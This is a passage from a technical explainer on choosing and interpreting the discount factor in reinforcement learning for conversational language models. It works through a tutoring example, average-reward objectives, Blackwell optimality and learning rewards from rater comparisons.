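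Users may also leave because of what the model wrote. In the tutoring example, suppose unskilled students stay with probability 0.95 after an answer but only q after a guiding question. Skilled students stay with probability 0.95 after every turn. With no other discount, always giving the answer is worth 1/0.05 = 20, and a skilled student is worth 40. Asking until the student is skilled is worth V = q(½ × 40 + ½V), or 20q/(1 − q/2), which exceeds 20 only if q is above 2/3. At q = 0.6, asking is worth about 17, so the tutor should give the answer. A developer who assumed that students stay with probability 0.95 after every turn would value asking at about 36 and wrongly choose it. White's variable discount can represent this case because it can depend on the reply.

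The reward in the absorbing state is zero whether the user left satisfied or angry, so any difference between those outcomes has to appear in an earlier reward. Adding a constant to every turn's reward would favour longer conversations if the constant is positive and shorter ones if it is negative.

### Why the return is finite and the values are unique

If no reward is larger than R in absolute value and γ is below 1, then

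|G| ≤ R + γR + γ²R + … = R/(1−γ)

so every conversation has a finite return, however long it lasts.

The Bellman equation has a unique solution for a finite set of states, because substituting two guesses into it shrinks the largest gap between them to at most γ times its former size. The set of possible transcripts is infinite, but the gap still shrinks this way if the guesses are bounded, because an average of gaps cannot exceed the largest gap. Substitution also keeps a guess bounded, because if its values never exceed B in absolute value, the new values never exceed R + γB.

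Successive substitutions then change a guess by at most d, γd, γ²d and so on, for a total of at most d/(1−γ). The guess therefore converges at every transcript to a limit that satisfies the equation. Substitution leaves any two bounded solutions unchanged, so the largest gap g between them satisfies g ≤ γg. Since γ < 1, g must be 0, and the equation has only one bounded solution.

For the best possible policy, the proof takes a maximum over replies instead of an average. It still works because the maxima of two functions never differ by more than the largest gap between the functions at any single reply.

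The word "bounded" matters here because transcripts never repeat. If every reward in an endless conversation is 0, every transcript is worth 0. But the function V = 1/γᵗ, where t is the number of turns so far, also satisfies the Bellman equation, since γ × 1/γᵗ⁺¹ = 1/γᵗ. At γ = 0.9 its values are 1, 1.11, 1.23 and so on, each 0.9 times the next. The proof excludes this function because it grows without limit. Developers can also exclude it by restricting the critic's output to between −R/(1−γ) and R/(1−γ).

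The same sum limits the effect of reward errors. By Chen and colleagues' bound, if each turn's reward is wrong by at most 0.05, a policy's value is wrong by at most 0.5 when γ = 0.9 and at most 5 when γ = 0.99.

### Total reward without a discount

RLHF usually trains with γ = 1 per token, so the proof above does not apply to it. Lee and Ryu (2025) point out in *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* that most convergence guarantees for policy-gradient methods, which include PPO, also assume γ < 1.

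An undiscounted total is useful only if it is finite. In the tutoring example with no ending, a tutor that teaches the skill and one that gives answers forever both collect infinite reward, so their totals can't be used to rank them. Lee and Ryu assume that the positive rewards and the negative rewards each have a finite expected sum under every policy. RLHF satisfies this assumption because it assigns a finite reward once, at the end of the reply.

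Even then, a tiny change in the policy can make the value jump. Lee and Ryu show this with a small abstract process, and a conversation can have the same structure. Suppose a model can continue a conversation politely for a reward of 0, or insult the user, which gives a reward of −1 and ends the conversation. If the model never insults the user, its value is 0. If it does so with probability 0.001 per turn, it will eventually insult the user, so its value is −1. The value is still −1 if the probability is one in a billion. This is a problem for gradient methods, which rely on small changes to the policy having small effects. With γ = 0.99 per turn, the value at probability 0.001 would be about −0.09 and would rise smoothly to 0 as the probability fell.

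A model can also postpone a reward forever. Suppose it can deliver a finished program for a reward of 1 on any turn. If γ = 1, waiting and delivering both have a Q-value of 1, so a policy that always chooses an action with the highest Q-value may wait on every turn and receive no reward. With any γ below 1, waiting has a Q-value of only γ, so the model should deliver immediately.

To solve this, Lee and Ryu first divide states into recurrent ones, to which the process is certain to return, and transient ones, which it visits only a finite number of times on average. If the total reward is finite, the expected reward in a recurrent state must be zero, since otherwise the total would grow without limit. All the value therefore comes from transient states. In the insult example, the value jumps because the polite conversation is recurrent if the probability of an insult is exactly 0 and transient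 if it is any higher. But a language model's output layer normally gives every token a positive probability, and Lee and Ryu prove that all policies that do so have the same recurrent and transient states.

The usual policy-gradient formula weights each state by a discounted count of visits, which breaks down at γ = 1. Lee and Ryu replace this with δ(s), the expected number of visits to a transient state s, which is finite. The gradient of the expected total reward is then

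∇V = Σₛ δ(s) Σₐ ∇π(a | s) Q(s, a)

Lee and Ryu also prove that natural policy gradient, a variant that rescales each update according to its effect on the policy's probabilities, converges with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/k after k updates. The proofs assume finitely many states and actions. Capping conversation length meets this condition, and every unfinished transcript is then transient because the text only grows. The gradient formula also applies to neural networks, but the convergence results require a separate parameter for each action in each state. The experiments used two small grid worlds, so they are only a modest check on the theory.

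Discounting can also prevent a model from finishing. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (2026) gives an example in which an agent has to move from position 0 to position 5. The five moves cost 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, while staying at 0 costs 1 per step forever. Without a discount, moving to 5 costs 15 and staying has infinite cost. At a discount factor of 0.9, moving costs about 11.4 and staying costs 10, so the optimal agent stays at 0 forever. At 0.95, the costs are about 13.1 and 20, so it moves. A coding assistant could similarly keep offering quick patches instead of starting a longer repair that would solve the problem.

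### Average reward per turn

For conversations without an end, developers can instead maximise the long-run average reward per turn:

r̄ = lim (1/N) E[r₀ + r₁ + … + r_N₋₁], as N grows without limit

The long-run average reward needs no discount factor, but it ignores any finite run of bad turns. A tutor that asks guiding questions from the start averages 2 per turn, and so does one that gives answers for 1,000 turns before switching to questions, because both end up with a permanently skilled student. For a real student, those 1,000 turns might be the whole course. With γ = 0.99 per turn, the first tutor's value is about 196 and the second's is about 100.

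The average reward per turn is useless with an absorbing state, since every conversation that ends averages 0. If the next conversation starts immediately instead, the average equals the expected reward per conversation divided by the expected number of turns. A model that earns 3 in two turns averages 1.5 and outranks one that earns 5 in five turns. This would make sense for a human expert with a queue of clients, but a chatbot can serve many users at once, so the total per conversation is probably closer to what its developer wants.

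*Average-Reward Soft Actor-Critic* (2025) notes that few average-reward algorithms exist for deep neural networks. A compromise is to keep the discount but subtract the average reward from every reward. *Reward Centering* (2024) reports that this substantially improves discounted methods on continuing tasks, with larger gains as γ approaches 1. However, *Extending Differential Temporal Difference Methods for Episodic Problems* (De Asis, Elsayed and He, 2026) warns that the subtraction can change which policy is optimal in episodic tasks, and proposes a version that preserves the ranking of policies.

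### The objection to discounting, and replies to it

Some researchers think discounting is the wrong objective for endless tasks. Naik, Shariff and colleagues argue in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (2019) that when a neural network represents the policy, usually no best discounted policy exists.

By the usual definition, an optimal policy has the highest value in every state. Such a policy exists if the developer can choose the action in each state separately. But a network has a limited number of parameters, and changing them to improve its replies in one state may worsen its replies in another. Suppose one version of a tutor has a value of 10 with beginners and 4 with advanced students, while another has values of 6 and 9. Neither has the higher value in both states, so neither is optimal by this definition.

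Weighting the states would settle the matter, but Naik and colleagues find problems with the obvious weightings. One option is to weight each state by how often the policy visits it in the long run. Let J be the average value under this weighting. The average reward this turn is r̄, and the next state has the same distribution as the current one, so

J = r̄ + γJ, which gives J = r̄/(1−γ)

Averaged over the states a policy visits in the long run, discounted value equals the average reward multiplied by 1/(1−γ). This factor is the same for every policy, so γ doesn't affect their ranking, and the objective is equivalent to average reward. Raising γ towards 1, the idea behind Blackwell optimality, leads to the same objective, but learning becomes less stable and nobody knows in advance how close to 1 is close enough. Weighting by the starting states is also unsuitable, because an agent in an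 endless task may never return to them.

They recommend maximising average reward instead. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) adopts their argument and adds that over long horizons the values of different actions can become nearly equal, which makes approximate values unreliable.

For most chatbots, weighting by the starting states seems reasonable, since new conversations begin all the time. *Optimistically Optimistic Exploration for Provably Efficient Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) calls this objective "arguably more natural" when the aim is to produce one good policy by the end of training. It requires that the learner can return to the start, which a developer can arrange by drawing another prompt. If 80% of students are beginners, the first tutor scores 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.8, higher than the second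 tutor's 6.6. If γ is the probability that a student continues, these scores are the expected total reward per conversation.

The choice depends on who starts the conversations. *Entropy Regularization with Discounted Future State Distribution in Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) points out that a policy optimal for one distribution of starting states may not be optimal for another. If 80% of students were advanced, the second tutor would beat the first, 8.4 to 5.2. Naik and colleagues' objection is also more persuasive for a companion chatbot with a long memory, since the user's first message may be years old and have little to do with today's conversation. Even there, the two objectives may not conflict much. *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* (2018) notes that discounted reward approximately equals average reward when γ is close to 1, although the discounted return must first be multiplied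 by 1−γ. The approximation is poor if the process takes much longer than the effective horizon to settle, as with the tutor that waits 1,000 turns.

### Replies that never end

A single reply can also go on forever. A language model finishes a reply by emitting an end token, and nothing in its design guarantees that it will. Suppose the probability of stopping after n tokens is 1/(n+1)², so it is 1/4 after the first token, 1/9 after the second and 1/16 after the third. The model could stop at any point, but the probability that it never does is

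3/4 × 8/9 × 15/16 × … = 1/2

The probabilities of all finite replies then add up to only 1/2. If the probability of stopping stayed above a fixed level, such as 1%, the reply would be certain to end. Malladi (2024), in *The Hidden Infinity in Preference Learning*, acknowledges that no model can produce an infinite reply, but points out that tiny probabilities on many such replies can add up to a large loss.

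When each time step is a turn, a reply that never ends has no next state, because the user never answers. If this happens with probability p, the probabilities of the next states add up to only 1−p. Modellers can fix this by assigning the missing p to the absorbing state, which reduces the probability that the conversation continues from c to c(1−p).

Endless replies also affect direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a language model on human comparisons without a separate reward model. Its derivation uses a sum over all possible replies:

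Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β)

Dividing by Z makes the ideal policy's probabilities add up to 1. Malladi observes that Z may not exist unless replies have a maximum length or the reward declines with length. For example, suppose the starting model stops with probability 1% after each token, and r/β grows by 0.02 per token. Each extra token multiplies the probability that a reply ends at that length by 0.99 and exp(r/β) by about 1.02, so the terms in Z keep growing and their sum is infinite. If r/β grows by only 0.005 per token, the terms shrink and the sum is finite. Z is also finite if the reward never exceeds some bound R, because Z is then at most exp(R/β).

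Rewards that grow with length are a realistic concern because models used as judges tend to favour longer replies, as Malladi notes. One remedy is length normalisation, which divides a reply's log-probability by its number of tokens. A 100-token reply with a log-probability of −120 scores −1.2, and a 200-token reply with one of −200 scores −1, so the longer reply ranks higher despite its lower total log-probability. Malladi interprets this score as an average reward per token and links discounting to a different remedy, a length penalty in DPO. Malladi calls the derivation hand-wavy and says it started from the method it was meant to justify, so it is better as intuition than as evidence that normalisation works.

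In practice, developers limit the number of tokens in a reply, which removes the infinite sums but leaves some replies unfinished. If the limit exists only in training, scoring a truncated reply as if it were complete wrongly treats the cut-off as an ending. If users face the same limit, the reply does end there, and it should get the score a user would give an unfinished answer.

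## Choosing the discount factor

In the tutoring example, the tutor should give the answer if γ is 0.5 per turn and ask a guiding question if γ is 0.9. The student and the rewards are the same in both cases, so a developer needs a good reason for choosing one value over another. There are four common reasons for discounting, and only two of them concern what is good for the user.

### Four reasons for discounting

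The discount factor γ can be part of the objective, the quantity the developer uses to judge the model. It can also be part of the estimator, the procedure that estimates advantages from sampled conversations during training. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, note that γ represents a preference for current rewards over later ones, but that in some applications it is an artificial parameter that helps the algorithm. Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *AdaGamma*, similarly treat γ as part of the problem when the goal is a discounted return and as a choice about estimation when the goal is an undiscounted return.

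| Reason for discounting | Where the discount belongs |
|---|---|
| The user values an earlier benefit more | The objective |
| The conversation may end | The objective, unless the data or the simulator already includes departures |
| Distant rewards are noisy and make learning unstable | The estimator |
| The mathematics is easier | The algorithm, at a value that leaves the choice of reply unchanged |

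A preference for earlier benefit rarely justifies much discounting per turn, because turns are short. *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert et al., 2026) converts an interest rate ρ into a discount factor with γ = 1/(1+ρ), so γ = 0.9 per turn corresponds to interest of 11% per turn. If a user discounts benefits at 5% a year and sends one message a day, γ should be about 0.9999 per turn, and even closer to 1 if the messages come once a minute. Some users are in a real hurry, such as an engineer whose server has just crashed, but their urgency doesn't justify a lower γ for conversations in general.

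The objective should account for the chance that the conversation ends, because turns that never happen yield no reward. As shown in the previous section, a constant probability c of continuing has the same effect as a discount factor of c.

Distant rewards make learning noisy because they depend on many random replies from both the model and the user. If each turn's reward has independent noise with variance 1, the variance of the return is 1/(1−γ²), which is about 5 at γ = 0.9 and about 50 at γ = 0.99. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015) introduced GAE, the method that PPO usually uses to estimate advantages. It starts from an undiscounted problem and adds γ only to reduce variance, though this introduces some bias.

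Mathematical convenience is the weakest reason for choosing a particular discount factor. The guarantees in the previous section hold for any γ below 1, so they don't help a developer choose between 0.9 and 0.99.

### A separate discount for training

*A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Zhang, Laroche and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes the discounts used in the objective, the critic and the actor, which is the part of the algorithm that updates the policy. In theory all three should be equal, but developers often train the critic with a γ below 1 and judge the model by its undiscounted reward.

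Zhang and colleagues tested this mismatch with PPO on simulated robots, in episodes of at most 1,000 steps, and averaged 30 runs for each setting. Although the objective was undiscounted, the best critic discount was always below 1, and a critic discount of exactly 1 usually hurt performance. Lower variance explains part of the benefit of discounting, but the benefit remained when the critic learned from one-step predictions, which are much less noisy. When they gave the critic extra sampled transitions, which should have reduced the noise further, performance with a critic discount of 1 became significantly worse on four of the six tasks. Their explanation is that a critic with a longer horizon has more trouble generalising to states it has not trained on. That would be a serious problem in conversation, where nearly every transcript is new.

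If the objective is discounted, the actor's update for a reply t turns after the opening should have weight γᵗ, which is 12% for t = 20 at γ = 0.9. Most code omits this weight, so late turns influence the policy as much as early ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that any benefit of omitting it comes from the network learning better features from the later steps. When they built tasks in which the reward changed sign partway through, so that late steps were a poor guide to early ones, training with the weight worked better than training without it.

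Training the critic with a lower γ also has an exact interpretation. Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, prove that for a standard method of learning values, using γ in place of the objective's discount γₑ is equivalent to keeping γₑ and adding a penalty

λV(s)², where λ = (γₑ − γ)/(2γ)

provided that the developer also rescales the rewards and the learning rate. Lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.9 gives λ = 0.05. The penalty discourages large value estimates, including those that are large only by accident. In experiments on 1,000 random grid worlds, a lower γ helped most when data were scarce. It also helped more when the data covered the states evenly and when the process was slow to move between different parts of the grid. Conversation data are scarce relative to the number of possible transcripts, but they are also very uneven, so it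 is hard to predict from these results how much a lower γ would help.

A discount chosen for the estimator can still change the model's behaviour. If the tutor's objective has γ = 0.99 but its critic uses 0.5, training favours giving the answer, even though under the objective that is worth 100 and asking is worth 196. This error is a bias, so more data would not correct it. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) shows that the bias in the policy gradient is at most proportional to 1−γ, and that raising γ slowly as the learning rate falls recovers the usual guarantees for the undiscounted objective.

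The best γ for estimation depends on how much data the developer has. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) replicated an earlier finding that agents planning with a learned model do best with an intermediate discount, and that the best value rises as the model becomes more accurate. This suggests that if collecting more data would be a reason to change γ, then γ is a parameter of the estimator, because what users value does not depend on the size of the training set.

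### Converting between steps and horizons

Few people have intuitions about the difference between 0.99 and 0.999, so it helps to convert γ into a number of steps. Besides the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), a developer can use the half-life, the delay at which a reward has lost half its weight:

half-life = ln(0.5)/ln(γ)

| γ per step | Effective horizon | Half-life | Weight of a reward 10 steps away |
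|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0.001 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 6.6 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 69 | 0.90 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 693 | 0.99 |

For γ close to 1, the half-life is about 69% of the effective horizon. A reward at the effective horizon still has about 37% of the weight of an immediate reward, so the horizon is not a cut-off.

If a reply has L tokens, a discount applied at every token compounds L times before the next turn:

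γ_turn = (γ_token)ᴸ

With 300-token replies, a discount factor of 0.99 per token is 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049 per turn, so the next turn's reward has almost no weight. A discount factor of 0.9 per turn requires 0.9^(1/300) ≈ 0.99965 per token. Yang and colleagues find that nearly all training frameworks for language models set γ to 1 and that researchers rarely explore other values. The effect of per-token discounting on later turns may explain this.

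A per-token discount matches a given per-turn discount at only one reply length. With a discount of 0.99965 per token, the next turn's reward is weighted by 0.97 after a 100-token reply and by 0.73 after a 900-token reply. A per-token discount therefore makes long replies less attractive even when the user doesn't mind reading them. A developer can discount turns equally by leaving γ at 1 within a reply and applying the discount once, when the user answers.

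### Solving the tutoring example

A skilled student earns 2 on every turn, so the value of that state is 2/(1−γ). Always giving the answer to an unskilled student is worth 1/(1−γ). If the tutor always asks, the reward this turn is 0, and the next state is equally likely to be skilled or unskilled:

V = 0 + γ(½ × 2/(1−γ) + ½V)

Collecting the terms in V gives V(1 − γ/2) = γ/(1−γ), and therefore

V = γ/((1−γ)(1−γ/2))

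Asking is better when γ/(1−γ/2) > 1, that is, when γ > 2/3. We don't need to check strategies that switch actions over time, such as asking twice and then giving up, because a discounted process with no deadline always has a best policy that takes the same action every time it reaches a given state.

| γ per turn | Always give the answer | Always ask | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | Answer |
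| 0.5 | 2 | 1.33 | Answer |
| 0.9 | 10 | 16.4 | Ask |
| 0.99 | 100 | 196 | Ask |

The row for γ = 0 describes standard RLHF.

Near the threshold, a small change in the per-token discount factor can reverse what the tutor should do. With 300-token replies, γ = 0.998 per token is about 0.55 per turn, so the tutor should give the answer. Raising γ to 0.999 per token makes it about 0.74 per turn, and the tutor should ask a question instead.

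Combining two discounts can also reverse the choice. Suppose the developer values benefits one turn later at 0.8 as much, and each student continues with probability 0.8. Either factor alone favours asking, by 6.67 to 5. Together they give a discount factor of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, which is below 2/3, so giving the answer is better, by 2.78 to 2.61. This decision is right if the developer really does prefer earlier benefits, but wrong if the developer chose the first 0.8 to represent departures, because departures are then counted twice.

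The threshold also depends on how often questions succeed. If a question succeeds with probability p instead of 1/2, the same algebra gives a threshold of 1/(1+p). At p = 0.2, asking is better only if γ is above 0.83, and at p = 0.1 only if it is above 0.91.

### A discount that depends on the state

An engineer whose server has crashed wants help immediately, but may be happy to spend an hour preventing the next crash once the server is running again. A single γ cannot describe both attitudes. Suppose the right factor is 0.5 per turn during the outage and 0.99 afterwards. A reward four turns away, with two of those turns during the outage, has weight 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.99 × 0.99 ≈ 0.25. A constant γ of 0.7 gives nearly the same weight, but once the server is running, it gives a reward ten turns away a weight of 0.03 instead of 0.90.

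Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, argues that rational preferences don't require a constant discount factor. He starts from seven axioms about preferences over prospects, each of which is a starting state paired with a policy to follow from there. Four of the axioms come from expected utility theory. The other three concern planning, and the most important is dynamic consistency, which requires an agent to rank future policies the same way just before and just after it acts.

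The discount follows from this axiom in a few steps. Expected utility represents the ranking before the action, and it also represents the ranking after it. By dynamic consistency, the two rankings are the same. Two expected-utility functions with the same ranking can differ only by an added constant and a positive multiplier, so

U(s, a, Π) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) E[U(s′, Π)]

where Π is the policy that the agent follows after taking action a. The added constant R is the reward and the multiplier Γ is the discount. Nothing in the axioms makes Γ the same in every state or for every action.

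Γ can even exceed 1 for some steps, provided that the distant future is still discounted. Earlier work in economics ruled this out because the utility of an agent that repeated such a step forever would grow without limit. Pitis replies that some steps cannot be repeated, such as the opening move in a chess game.

Pitis uses a walker on a cliff with three parallel paths to show what a fixed γ cannot represent. The walker can jump down but never climb back up. Staying on the low path forever has a utility of 100, the middle path 0 and the high path 50. If γ = 0.9 and the rewards reproduce the utilities of the best plans, staying on the middle path has a value of −20 and staying on the high path −30, which reverses the walker's preference between the two. Pitis proves that other fixed values of γ also fail.

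There is a good argument for keeping a constant γ anyway. For any fixed γ below 1, Pitis shows that one reward function gives every state and action the correct utility as long as the agent behaves optimally afterwards:

R(s, a) = U\*(s, a) − γE[U\*(s′)]

An agent that found the optimal policy would therefore lose nothing. But a developer needs to know the optimal utilities U\* to write down this reward. A trained language model will also not be optimal, and training could still select the worse of two imperfect policies, as with the middle and high paths.

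Wang and colleagues use a state-dependent discount for a different purpose, to improve the estimator. Their method trains a small network to choose a γ between 0.9 and 0.999 for each state. Training this network to minimise the critic's prediction error fails because lowering γ makes the target depend less on the critic's uncertain estimate of the future, so the network can reduce the error without learning anything about the task. In one test, the discounts it chose were nearly identical across states, with a standard deviation of 0.0014. They instead trained the network to match a return measured over several steps with a separate reference discount, and the standard deviation rose to 0.022.

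With this change, the average score on a simulated humanoid rose from about 5,370 to 6,910 under soft actor-critic. On a navigation task, the score under PPO rose from 22.6 to 26.3. The method also beat a fixed discount in a four-week trial in a recommender system at JD Logistics. These results are decent reasons to try the method in training, but a γ learned this way reflects how predictable the future is and doesn't measure how much users care about it.

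### Plans that reverse themselves

An agent can stay consistent when its discount factor varies with the state, but it may not when the factor varies with the delay before a reward. With a constant γ, each extra turn of delay multiplies a reward's weight by γ. Under hyperbolic discounting, the weight of a reward t turns away might be 1/(1+t), so each extra turn reduces the weight by a smaller proportion than the last.

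Suppose that five turns from now, a tutor can either give a student the answer, for a reward of 2, or wait one more turn while the student works it out, for a reward of 3.

| When the tutor compares them | Give the answer | Wait one more turn |
|---|---|---|
| Five turns in advance | 2/6 = 0.33 | 3/7 = 0.43 |
| When the moment comes | 2/1 = 2 | 3/2 = 1.5 |

The tutor plans to wait but then gives the answer, although it has learned nothing new in between. With a constant γ, it would compare 2γ⁵ with 3γ⁶ in advance, and 2 with 3γ when the time comes to choose. The two comparisons differ only by the common factor γ⁵, so they have the same result and the tutor would keep to its plan.

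*Equilibrium policies when preferences are time inconsistent* (2008) gives the general condition for time consistency, which goes back to the economist Robert Strotz. The relative weight of two future dates must not change as time passes. When time is measured in whole turns, this means that the weight at delay k+1 divided by the weight at delay k must be the same for every k. If that ratio is γ, the weight at delay k is γᵏ, so only exponential discounting meets the condition.

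This result assumes that the weight depends only on delay. *Time Consistent Discounting* (2011) extends it to weights that can also change with the agent's age. For example, a tutor preparing a student for an exam on turn 20 could give full weight to every turn up to the exam and none afterwards. Each weight is fixed to a particular turn, so the tutor gives turns 15 and 16 the same relative weight whether it is planning on turn 1 or turn 14, and its plans don't reverse as time passes.

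*Time-consistent stopping under decreasing impatience* (2015) describes three ways for an agent to deal with inconsistent preferences. A naive agent replaces its plan at every moment. A pre-committed agent sticks to its first plan. A sophisticated agent anticipates its future preferences and chooses a plan it will still want to follow later.

A developer can end up with non-exponential weights by accident. Suppose again that half of all users continue with probability 0.5 after each turn and the other half with probability 0.95. Averaged over all users, turn 2 is only 72.5% as likely to happen as turn 1, but turn 11 is about 95% as likely as turn 10. If the developer restarts this average curve at every turn, the model will initially plan to wait on turn 10 for a reward of 1.2 instead of taking 1, because 1.2 × 0.95 = 1.14. On turn 10, it will value waiting at only 1.2 × 0.725 = 0.87 and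 take the 1. The developer can avoid this reversal by updating the probability that the user is in the second group. After ten turns this is above 99%, so the model should still use a continuation probability close to 0.95.

People may also be inconsistent. Pitis cites a review concluding that the standard discounted utility model has little empirical support as a description of human behaviour. A student might ask for hints on Sunday and for the answer on Thursday night, an hour before the deadline. A developer then has to decide which request the model should serve, whatever γ they fit to the student's behaviour.

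### Blackwell optimality

A policy is Blackwell optimal if it is optimal for every discount factor sufficiently close to 1. In the tutoring example, asking meets this standard because it is the best choice at every γ above 2/3. Grand-Clément and Petrik suggest that Blackwell optimality can be a useful standard when the right discount factor is unknown. It is stricter than maximizing the average reward per turn. The tutor described earlier, which waits 1,000 turns before asking questions, has the best possible long-run average, but it is not Blackwell optimal because it has a lower value at every γ above 2/3 than a tutor that asks from the start.

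Every MDP with finitely many states and actions has a Blackwell-optimal policy. The value of a fixed policy is a ratio of two polynomials in γ, like γ/((1−γ)(1−γ/2)) above, so the values of two policies are either always equal or equal at only finitely many points. Only finitely many policies always make the same choice in the same state, so there is a last point at which the values of any two of them cross, and the ranking doesn't change beyond it.

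Before that point, the optimal policy can change several times. *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) notes that the values of γ from 0 to 1 divide into finitely many segments, each with an optimal policy, and that the same policy can be optimal in more than one segment. In an example from Grand-Clément and Petrik, one action gives a reward of 1 immediately and nothing afterwards. Another gives 0 now, 6 on the next step and −8 on the one after, as a confident but wrong diagnosis might in a conversation. The second action's discounted return is 6γ − 8γ², which is greater than 1 only when γ is between 1/4 and 1/2. A developer who tested only γ = 0.2 and γ = 0.6 would find the first action best both times and miss the segment where the second is better.

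Grand-Clément and Petrik call the threshold the Blackwell discount factor and define it as the point above which every discounted-optimal policy is also Blackwell optimal. It can be higher than the point from which a particular Blackwell-optimal policy is always optimal. Their example has a third action, worth (8/3)γ − (16/9)γ², which equals the immediate payment of 1 at γ = 3/4 and is worth less at every other γ. The immediate payment is optimal from 1/2 upwards, but an algorithm run at exactly 3/4 might return the third action, so the threshold is 3/4. In the tutoring example, the two points are both 2/3.

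For larger problems, the threshold can be extremely close to 1. Allamigeon and colleagues cite constructions in which 1/(1−threshold) is on the order of 2^(n/3) for n states. With 60 states, that is an effective horizon of about a million steps. The computation needed to solve a discounted problem also grows with 1/(1−γ), so setting γ very close to 1 to be safe takes a lot of computation. The cited constructions are worst cases, and an ordinary problem may have a much lower threshold.

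A more basic difficulty is that a Blackwell-optimal policy may not exist for conversations, because the set of possible transcripts is infinite. Suppose a tutor can spend any number of turns n on preparation that earns no reward, after which every turn earns a reward of 1 − 1/n. The best n is 4 at γ = 0.9, 10 or 11 at γ = 0.99 and 32 at γ = 0.999. It keeps growing as γ approaches 1, so no single policy is optimal for all γ close to 1. Limiting the conversation length or the set of policies under consideration avoids this problem. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) limits the set of policies in its analysis of how long a model should reason before answering.

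Blackwell optimality is also the wrong goal if users actually leave early. When students continue with probability 0.6 per turn, the tutor should give the answer, even though asking is Blackwell optimal.

### A procedure for choosing γ

1. Fix the time step and measure typical reply lengths. State γ per turn, and convert it to tokens only if the training code requires it.
2. Estimate how often users continue after each turn, and check whether the training conversations already end when users leave. If they do, leave departures out of γ.
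3. Add a preference for earlier benefit only if there is evidence that users have one. Convert it from calendar time to turns and multiply it by the factor for departures, if there is one.
4. Compare the half-life with the slowest benefit that matters. If a student needs 20 turns to master a skill, γ = 0.9 gives the reward that follows a weight of only 12%.
5. Fix this γ for evaluation. Tune the critic's discount separately, and keep whichever value produces the model with the best return under the evaluation γ.
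6. Repeat the comparison of policies over a range of γ, and record where the best choice changes.

A grid of γ values should be more closely spaced near 1. Pitis points out that raising γ from 0.990 to 0.991 increases the value of a constant stream of rewards by more than 10%, whereas raising it from 0.500 to 0.501 adds only 0.2%. A reasonable grid is γ = 0, 0.5, 0.67, 0.8, 0.9, 0.95, 0.98 and 0.99, which gives effective horizons of about 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 turns. Returns grow with γ, but multiplying each return by 1−γ puts them on a common scale.

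Training a new language model for each γ would be expensive. A cheaper test is to take a few existing models, record the reward on every turn of their conversations, and recompute the returns with different values of γ. This shows whether the ranking of those models depends on γ. It cannot reveal a better policy that training with another γ would have found, so the test should ideally include at least one model trained with a long horizon.

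The sweep should also vary the other uncertain numbers. Suppose the tutor's developer estimates that 85% to 95% of students continue after each turn and that a question works with probability p between 0.3 and 0.6. The threshold 1/(1+p) is then between 0.63 and 0.77, below the whole range for γ, so the tutor should ask, and a more precise estimate of γ would not change that decision. If p could be as low as 0.1, the threshold could be as high as 0.91, which is inside the range for γ. The developer should then find out how well the questions work and how many students stay before training the tutor to ask them.

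## Learning a reward from comparisons of replies and conversations

In the tutoring example, every turn has a known reward. For real conversations, developers usually infer rewards from raters' comparisons, which requires an assumption about how raters choose. The most common assumption is that raters add up the reward in the text they see. Another is that they judge how far each reply falls short of the best one available. Whether RLHF ignores later turns depends largely on which assumption is true.

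### The logistic model of a comparison

A segment σ is a stretch of conversation that a rater compares with another. It can be a single reply or many turns. Its partial return is the discounted reward inside it,

G(σ) = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁

for a segment of n turns. The usual model turns the difference between two partial returns into a probability with the logistic function:

P(σ₁ preferred to σ₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(G(σ₂) − G(σ₁)))

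Two segments with equal returns each have a probability of 1/2 of being preferred. A difference of 1 gives the better segment a probability of 0.73, and a difference of 3 gives it 0.95. In the tutoring example, the answer's reward on the current turn is 1 higher than the question's, so a rater who compares immediate rewards prefers the answer with probability 0.73. To train a reward model, the developer adjusts the model's scores to make the raters' choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the average of −log P over the segments they chose.

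Under this model, the size of a reward difference affects only how consistently raters choose. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) shows that perfectly consistent choices can therefore fail to identify the better policy. In a conversational version of the paper's example, a user reports a fault without naming their software version. The language model can ask, for a reward of 0, or guess, with an even chance of being right. A wrong guess has a reward of −10. Consistent raters who see the outcomes rank a right guess above asking and asking above a wrong guess, whether the reward for a right guess is 9 or 11. But guessing is the better policy only if that reward is more than 10. Occasional inconsistency would reveal the difference in principle, but under the logistic model raters would choose asking over a right guess only once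 in about 8,000 comparisons if the reward is 9, and once in about 60,000 if it is 11.

### Why single replies contain no information about γ

If each segment is a single reply, then n = 1 and the partial return is just r₀. The discount factor has disappeared:

P(reply 1 preferred to reply 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(s, a₂) − r(s, a₁)))

The comparisons are therefore equally likely under every value of γ. A developer who learns rewards of 1 for the answer and 0 for the question can combine them with any γ, but the best tutor gives answers if γ = 0 per turn and asks questions if γ = 0.99. More comparisons of the same kind would not help the developer choose. The 2022 paper by Knox and colleagues points out that InstructGPT and several other well-known language models were trained on comparisons of this kind.

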